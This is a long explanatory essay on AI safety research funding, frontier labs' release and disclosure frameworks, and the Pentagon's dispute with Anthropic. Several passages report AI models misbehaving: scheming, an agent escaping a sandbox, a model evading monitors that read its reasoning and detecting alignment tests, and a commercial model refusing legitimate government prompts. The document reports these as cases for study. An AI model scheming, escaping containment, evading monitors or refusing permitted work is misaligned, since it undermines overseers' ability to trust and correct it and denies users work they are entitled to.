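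None of the 15 original challenges, nor any of the nine that replaced them, is devoted to protecting civilians or to the law of armed conflict. DARPA defines control as making a system carry out human intent reliably. That protects a commander from a system that doesn't do what the commander intends. It gives less protection to people the system could harm, because a perfectly controlled system will also carry out a bad order.

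### Fundamental research with a citizenship rule

DARPA described AI Forge as "fundamental AI research" in its request for information, a label DARPA (2026) repeats in its official listing. Under DARPA's general policy, awards for fundamental research have no citizenship requirements, apart from the exceptions in the Carter memo. Yet DARPA said in the request for information that it expected to limit a project's key personnel to US citizens and permanent residents.

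The sponsors later narrowed the limit to principal investigators and co-investigators for the first cycle. A foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa could serve as a faculty researcher or technical lead. However, every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, must submit a signed justification, another form and two identity documents, and DARPA must approve each participant before they take part in the pitch phase.

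Suppose the best expert on the vehicle paper is an Indian professor with an H-1B visa. She can design the experiments and direct the technical work, but a colleague has to lead the project officially. She cannot present her idea to the council because only a principal investigator or co-investigator may present on Pitch Day. If her colleague is a permanent resident, he can present it, but he also needs approval first.

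Directive 189 does not clearly forbid the citizenship rule, because the directive protects the products of fundamental research, such as papers and data, and the rule affects who does the work. DARPA's own promise is much harder to reconcile with the rule. The memo's exceptions cover military performance and critical manufacturing, which don't seem to describe projects whose software is supposed to be open source. If an exception did apply, the work would no longer count as fundamental.

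The rule also differs from DARPA's usual screening for ties to countries of concern, which even an American may have. AI Forge would bar a Canadian without such ties from leading a project unless they had become a permanent resident.

The sponsors have not explained the rule in the request for information or in the answers on the forum's site. On the forms, applicants enter Marge as the DARPA contact, Pitch Day as the purpose of the visit and "Fundamental Research" as the classification level, so the approvals may just be DARPA's ordinary procedure for foreign visitors. But a visitor check does not explain why an approved foreign researcher cannot lead.

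DARPA may want leaders who can later move on to sensitive work. It asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified information and classified research, and Marge's chart mentions secure facility clearances and "operationally-relevant data". But a security clearance normally requires citizenship, and AI Forge accepts permanent residents. This rule is closer to the one in export control law, which counts both citizens and permanent residents as "U.S. persons". If DARPA took the rule from there, it borrowed from controls that are not supposed to apply to fundamental research.

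The Army Research Laboratory warned TBAM applicants that it might require particular citizenship as a result of a security review, but in AI Forge the requirement applies to every project from the start. Universities may have trouble with it too. At MIT, the provost has to approve any campus project with restrictions on "publication or access", and might have to decide whether a rule about who can lead the research counts as such a restriction.

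DARPA could clear this up in a sentence by naming the law or regulation behind the rule, which is roughly what officials are supposed to confirm under the Carter memo when they restrict research on campus.

### What safety research gains and what it gives up

The most obvious gain is access for university researchers, many of whom could study the safety of frontier models but few of whom can afford to run large-scale experiments on them. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), Marge said the program was for research that needs both massive scale and deep work, which neither companies nor universities could easily do alone.

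It is not yet clear how much access researchers will get to the companies' models. Credits normally pay for using a model through its maker's interface, which is enough to study how it behaves. One of the first-cycle interpretability challenges is explicitly designed for researchers who cannot see a model's internals. Another involves finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision, which requires the model itself. Unless the companies grant more than credits, teams working on that challenge may have to use models that anyone can download, which are usually less capable than the ones the military wants to understand.

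There is also a good argument that the military needs this research more than most users do. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) starts from two principles in existing government frameworks: a model should do its job dependably, and people should be able to shut it off when it misbehaves. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argues that both may fail if a model is "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its operators don't share. On this view, armed forces will use these models anyway, so it is better to test them for scheming first.

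*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which appeared more than a year before AI Forge, makes nearly the opposite case about a broader trend it calls "safety revisionism". Traditional safety engineering starts from an agreed level of acceptable risk and tests whether a system meets it. The paper argues that AI technologists have replaced these methods and terms with vague ones of their own, which help the military adopt AI sooner while lowering the standard it has to meet.

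Some features of AI Forge support this criticism. DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. It tells frontier companies that taking part will expand their "national security credibility" and let them help shape the means of verifying future AI systems. Companies are thus advising on tests that their own models may later have to pass. Leaving them out would be foolish because they know the models best, but an independent board could check their advice. Neither advisory board in Marge's chart clearly has that job.

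On the other hand, DARPA asks for fairly demanding evidence: measurements that others can repeat, tests that a model cannot game, and estimates of rare catastrophic failures as well as average performance. Such research can improve how risk is measured, and it could also give an official grounds for refusing to deploy a system. But AI Forge sets no level of risk at which anyone would have to refuse, so the agencies that want to use the models will decide how much risk is acceptable.

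AI Forge's effect on the rest of the field depends partly on what other money is available. In 1980, Leonard Adleman could object that he had applied to NSF and did not want the NSA as his sponsor. In AI Forge, the civilian and military sponsors work together, so a researcher who wants the NSF-backed money and model credits also has to accept DARPA's priorities. NSF says the program will benefit "U.S. national security and, ultimately, all Americans". AI Forge adds to the field if NSF also pays for safety research with no military purpose. But if NSF comes to rely on AI Forge to fund safety research, researchers will have to find other support for nonmilitary questions, such as how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

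### Awards and results so far

The first cycle had closed by the fall of 2026, and the forum promised to publish its next schedule on October 23. GovSignals' counters still showed no active projects or published outcomes after the first cycle closed, and DARPA's page for the program lists no awards. Riverside may have been negotiating subcontracts at the time, since the council picks the winners before anyone signs a subcontract.

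Even a project that began in the fall of 2026 would not have to demonstrate its results until the fall of 2027. If the sponsors keep to their schedule, by then they will have revised the list of challenges at least twice since the team wrote its abstract.

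## How frontier AI companies decide what to publish and release

The companies that advise DARPA on AI Forge pay for most of their own research. When Anthropic, Google or OpenAI funds the work itself, it has no contracting officer to ask for permission, and no budget category determines whether it can publish or release the results. The company decides whether to publish a piece of research, which nobody can take back once it is out. It also decides whether to release a model and to whom, and it can partly reverse that decision as long as the model runs only on its own computers.

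The main companies' safety frameworks for releases began as voluntary documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### One safety framework, step by step

Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the idea as a set of "if-then" commitments, which require specific protections if a model has a specific dangerous capability. Version 2.2, from May 2025, shows the procedure most clearly, although Anthropic has since replaced it.

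Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. The model crosses the capability threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological weapon. Staff test for this, including with a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a determined user may find a way around the refusals. If staff cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, they must treat it as if it had crossed it.

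The model then needs stricter safeguards, which Anthropic called the ASL-3 standard. These include better security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and filters that block help with weapons. While engineers put the safeguards in place, other staff carry out a second assessment to confirm that the model does not need even stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release the model only once the safeguards were working and that assessment was complete.

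The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees compliance with the policy, made the final decision. They had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust.

This procedure considers how much a result could help somebody do harm, a question the Pentagon's publication rules mostly leave out. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. The last step is the weak point, because the company that has to obey the rule can rewrite it.

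Anthropic has revised its safety policy several times. Some changes made the policy more precise. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and one for the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. In May, it widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. The narrower requirement may have been more realistic, but the timing made it look as though the company had adjusted it to fit what it could do.

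A much larger change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, and according to GovAI, that promise lasted through version 2.2. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. That may well be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when the promise was one of the main reasons to take the policy seriously.

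OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks with different decision-makers and exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can delay a release. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly. Google DeepMind tests its models for "critical capability levels" and tries to detect when a model is approaching one. It has warned that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

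All three companies have therefore left themselves a way to loosen their rules under competitive pressure. California's SB 53 limits this freedom a little by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification. This gives lawmakers a record of each time a company loosens its rules, though the law does not set the thresholds.

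### Publishing research, from GPT-2 to DeepMind's embargo

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce false news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how outside universities studied possible misuse in the meantime. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

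When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, critics accused it of exaggerating the danger and of keeping academics from checking its work. Two graduate students at Brown University had built a comparable model by August, which showed how little time such a delay can gain once the method is public. The delay was probably more than GPT-2 needed, but it had few drawbacks and gave the company practice in releasing a model in stages.

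Commercial secrecy has since become a stronger reason to hold back papers. In April 2025, the Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* reported, citing interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One person said the company had blocked a paper on security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. DeepMind denied blocking such papers and said it routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy.

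If a DeepMind researcher wrote the vehicle paper, the company could block its publication because it was dangerous, because a competitor might use the method, or because it made a product look bad. The researcher might never learn which reason mattered most. Directive 189 protects a university team with a 6.1 grant, but company employees have no similar protection.

### Two cryptographic discoveries

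In November 2026, DeepMind published two papers in which its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to attack the public-key system RSA. Both papers concern 1,024-bit keys, an old size. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, describes the agents' work.

The first paper, written with cryptographers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, is about forging digital signatures. An attacker gets a signing service to process about 4 billion chosen requests and uses the answers to forge a signature without learning the private key. Another group had carried out this attack over five months. Two DeepMind agents repeated it in less than four days, using computation equal to about 391 years on a single processor core, down from 1,380. They wrote some 33,500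 lines of code and fixed their own errors. They used less computation mainly because of better code and organization. The agents attacked a software imitation of a signing device instead of a real one.

The second paper is about factoring, which would reveal the private key itself. An attacker could in theory share preparatory work among many keys, cutting the computation needed for each additional key about 30-fold. Nobody has yet implemented this method.

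There were good reasons to publish. The signature attack had been public since September, when TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* described 1,024-bit keys as deprecated. US standards had long forbidden using them for new signatures. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The papers gave owners of old equipment another reason to replace it, and an attacker would still need enormous computing power and access to a cooperative signing service.

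Two other companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), made the opposite choice a month later. On December 5 they announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

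Coordinated disclosure, with its 45-day deadline, would not work well here because no vendor can patch a flaw in mathematics. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of systems that rest on different mathematics and that NIST has standardized to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will presumably take longer. If the companies published a working method now, attackers could use it until those moves were finished.

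The case for naming the affected systems is stronger. A hospital with limited staff needs to know which of its systems are weak to decide sensibly which to replace first. But naming the systems would also show every capable attacker where to look, and the two companies made the discovery separately, which suggests that others could too.

Secrecy about the details also made the public warning confusing. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi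 and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' joint statement as part of a coordinated attempt to calm people down.

Anthropic has published papers on one of its cryptographic findings, a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards. It announced two days before the NSA's warning that unreleased models had found the attack, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. Across the three cases, the companies published attacks that were old or impractical and withheld those that seemed to threaten systems still in use. This rule, which depends on the likely harm, is sensible, but outsiders can check only the cases in which the companies published.

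In the December 2026 arrangement, the companies approached the government, whereas in the early 1980s the NSA had to ask academics for their manuscripts and the authors kept the final say. The companies have not explained who had the final say on disclosure, or what would have happened if they and the officials had disagreed.

The NSA is also still responsible for both defense and reading foreign communications, so it could benefit from a flaw that only it and two companies know about. By urging everyone to replace the weak systems at once, it gave up much of that advantage, which is some evidence that it put defense first. The period between the companies' reports and the public warning is harder to judge because they will not say how long it lasted.

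### Releasing a model to some people

A company that runs a model on its own computers can choose who uses it, monitor what they do and cut off their access. Anthropic has used this control with its Mythos models, which are strong at finding software flaws. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave access to the first Mythos model to a group of large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and dozens of other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

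Through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, security professionals who apply and verify their identity can use the company's models for work the models would otherwise refuse, such as studying how an attack works.

A company that offers model access only to well-known organizations it picks may overlook a volunteer who maintains a widely used code library alone. Accepting applications lets the company reach that volunteer, but an attacker with a respectable job can also apply. Both methods resemble the Pentagon's Distribution Statements B to F, which limit a document to certain readers. However, anyone who receives a document can copy it, whereas a company that hosts its model has a record of suspicious requests and can cut off the customer who made them.

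DARPA, by contrast, required teams in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their bug-finding systems to everyone. Those systems were less capable than the Mythos models, and much of their ability came from commercial models that the companies could still restrict. Restricting a model works only until someone else releases an equally good one, so it gives defenders a head start of uncertain length, much as CERT's private warnings to vendors did.

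The cryptographic discoveries have led to further restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models. They also say they are strengthening safeguards on both internal and commercial models so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures that went beyond restricting access. Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it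 in research to make later models more capable.

The delay was meant to give staff time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

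The 14-day wait addresses a different danger, that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, so that people could test a new model before it began to shape the next one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time each measure would buy:

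| Measure | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

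The first figure is small because Anthropic delayed only one stage of the work. Its researchers can keep running smaller experiments, improving their methods and training existing models further, so they can recover much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. All these numbers come from a simulation of events that have not happened, and the estimates for the waiting periods have wide ranges. The ranking is still useful because it suggests that a short wait for every new model may gain more time than a longer one-time delay.

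Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, so he could be right even if Lifland's estimate of when the danger arrives is correct. A delay can put a company at a serious disadvantage while doing the public little good.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up much. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another answered that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Nobody outside the company could settle the argument from the announcement. In the paragraph on the delay, Amodei wrote of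 holding Anthropic to a higher standard of alignment and security, but he named no test for whether it had met that standard.

Lifland's own disagreement with Amodei is deeper. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than the American lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for one. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and treats cooperation with China as one part of a larger plan.

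### OpenAI's proposal for a stopping point

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The proposal would extend the if-then idea of a safety framework to the whole industry. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and cross each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

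The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the idea a week earlier, when Jakub Pachocki proposed it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

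*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Because this small change accompanied a large change in what the models could do, companies would need to set any limit based on loss very precisely.

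Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with two main objections. First, each company measures its loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same thing as a score of 0.76 at Anthropic. Second, perplexity describes a model after pretraining, before later training makes it much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and Kaplan thinks that may be more dangerous.

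The first objection is fairly easy to address, since a neutral body could test every model on a secret set of text. The second is harder because perplexity, like SARA's count of human interventions, is easy to measure but leaves out much that matters. A limit on perplexity would push companies to improve whatever it leaves out.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had already shown that it could stop on its own when, in September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for tests. It says the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are necessary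 so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Anthropic took a step without waiting for an agreement, but Lifland's estimates suggest that a step one company can realistically take alone may be too small to matter much.

### Checks from outside the company

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Companies write these cards themselves, but they can include unflattering results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

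Governments also do some testing, in the United States through NIST's AI center. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. This problem affects both company and government tests.

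Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, could check more than a finished model. Anthropic committed to the idea earlier in the fall and has begun working with some. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. These evaluators might be able to tell whether the six-week delay was real, but they could not stop a release. Amodei wants the government to have the power to stop both commercial releases and internal training, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature.

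A company's owners and directors can also restrain it. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave those shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven cofounders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

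This structure protects Anthropic from investors who object to delaying the next model. If a chief executive wanted to weaken the safety framework, the trust could in principle elect directors who would refuse. But the trust's powers can be amended, and Amodei is both a founder and the person who decides on releases. Little public evidence shows how the trust would act in a serious disagreement with him.

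### Resignations in protest

Employees who disagree with a decision can object internally or leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to *AISN #81* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. The two men seem to have disagreed more about whether a responsible person should work at Anthropic than about the danger.

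David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI's September pause supports its claim that it slows down when necessary. But Robinson's criticism is more troubling than an ordinary complaint, because outsiders rely on reports like the ones he oversaw to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests.

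On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. Departures like Coxon's drew public attention that an internal memo would not have. But the frameworks depend on employees willing to report that a model has crossed a threshold when their colleagues want to release it, and each company could more easily ignore its own rules if those employees left.

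## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A frontier AI company follows its own safety framework and has customers agree to a usage policy that bars certain uses of its models. In 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept two limits in Anthropic's usage policy. When Anthropic would not drop them, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Federal courts in California and Washington have since disagreed about whether the declaration was legal.

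### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

In 2018, Google's own employees demanded limits on its work for the Pentagon. The company was helping with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

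The companies later loosened such policies. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

Intelligence and defense agencies had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

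These two limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger while they were in force, and during that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Starting in December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email.

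On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. That month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. News reports soon detailed the dispute.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implies that the Pentagon needs a company it was also threatening to label a risk.

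Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Afterward, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the reasons, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Anthropic received the notice, and Michael sent Amodei another email about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The two sides never reached a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

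### What the designation does

Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the label prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove the company's products from their own systems.

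Suppose an engineering company is designing a bridge for a city and a radio for the Army. Under the designation, it could use Claude for the bridge but not the radio. Hegseth's announcement would have required it to stop buying from Anthropic altogether to keep the Army as a customer. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the broader ban.

Even the narrower version may scare customers away. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. After the appeals ruling in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The government replied in the California case that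 Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but that is weak evidence because the judge had blocked most of the measures by then.

### What each side feared

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. The Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also asked about Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

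The technical part of this argument failed in the lawsuit. Anthropic showed that it delivers a fixed model, which it cannot reach, alter or shut off once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use. The government offered no contrary evidence, and its lawyers turned to a narrower concern that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than similar AI models; the difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

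A better argument for the government than the risk of sabotage is that a model trained to be cautious may refuse a legitimate request at a bad moment, and nobody can fully predict when. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but there might be no time for that in combat. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

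However, the two contract terms contributed little to that danger. A clause that Anthropic cannot enforce through software does not make a model shut down, and deleting the clause would not change how Claude behaves. To address that behavior, the Pentagon would have needed promises about training and more tests of when the model refuses.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. For example, an agency can buy commercial records of where people's phones have been. An analyst might use them to follow a few dozen people, while an AI system could follow millions, perhaps without breaking any law.

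The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the dispute was mainly over who had the right to decide. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. These are good arguments against the designation, but they would not be arguments against merely ending the contract.

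### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

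Lin also found that the designation violated the 2010 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She took this to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written it. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, without discussing any. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted.

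The company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his authority. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the 2018 law go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, three judges there declined to pause the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war.

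On September 25 the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The case depended heavily on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

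Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as a defense against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on Pentagon systems | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
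| Does a risk require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused its terms |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The designation stands |

The two laws use different words, so both courts could be right about the definition. They are much less likely to both be right about motive, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and for largely the same reasons.

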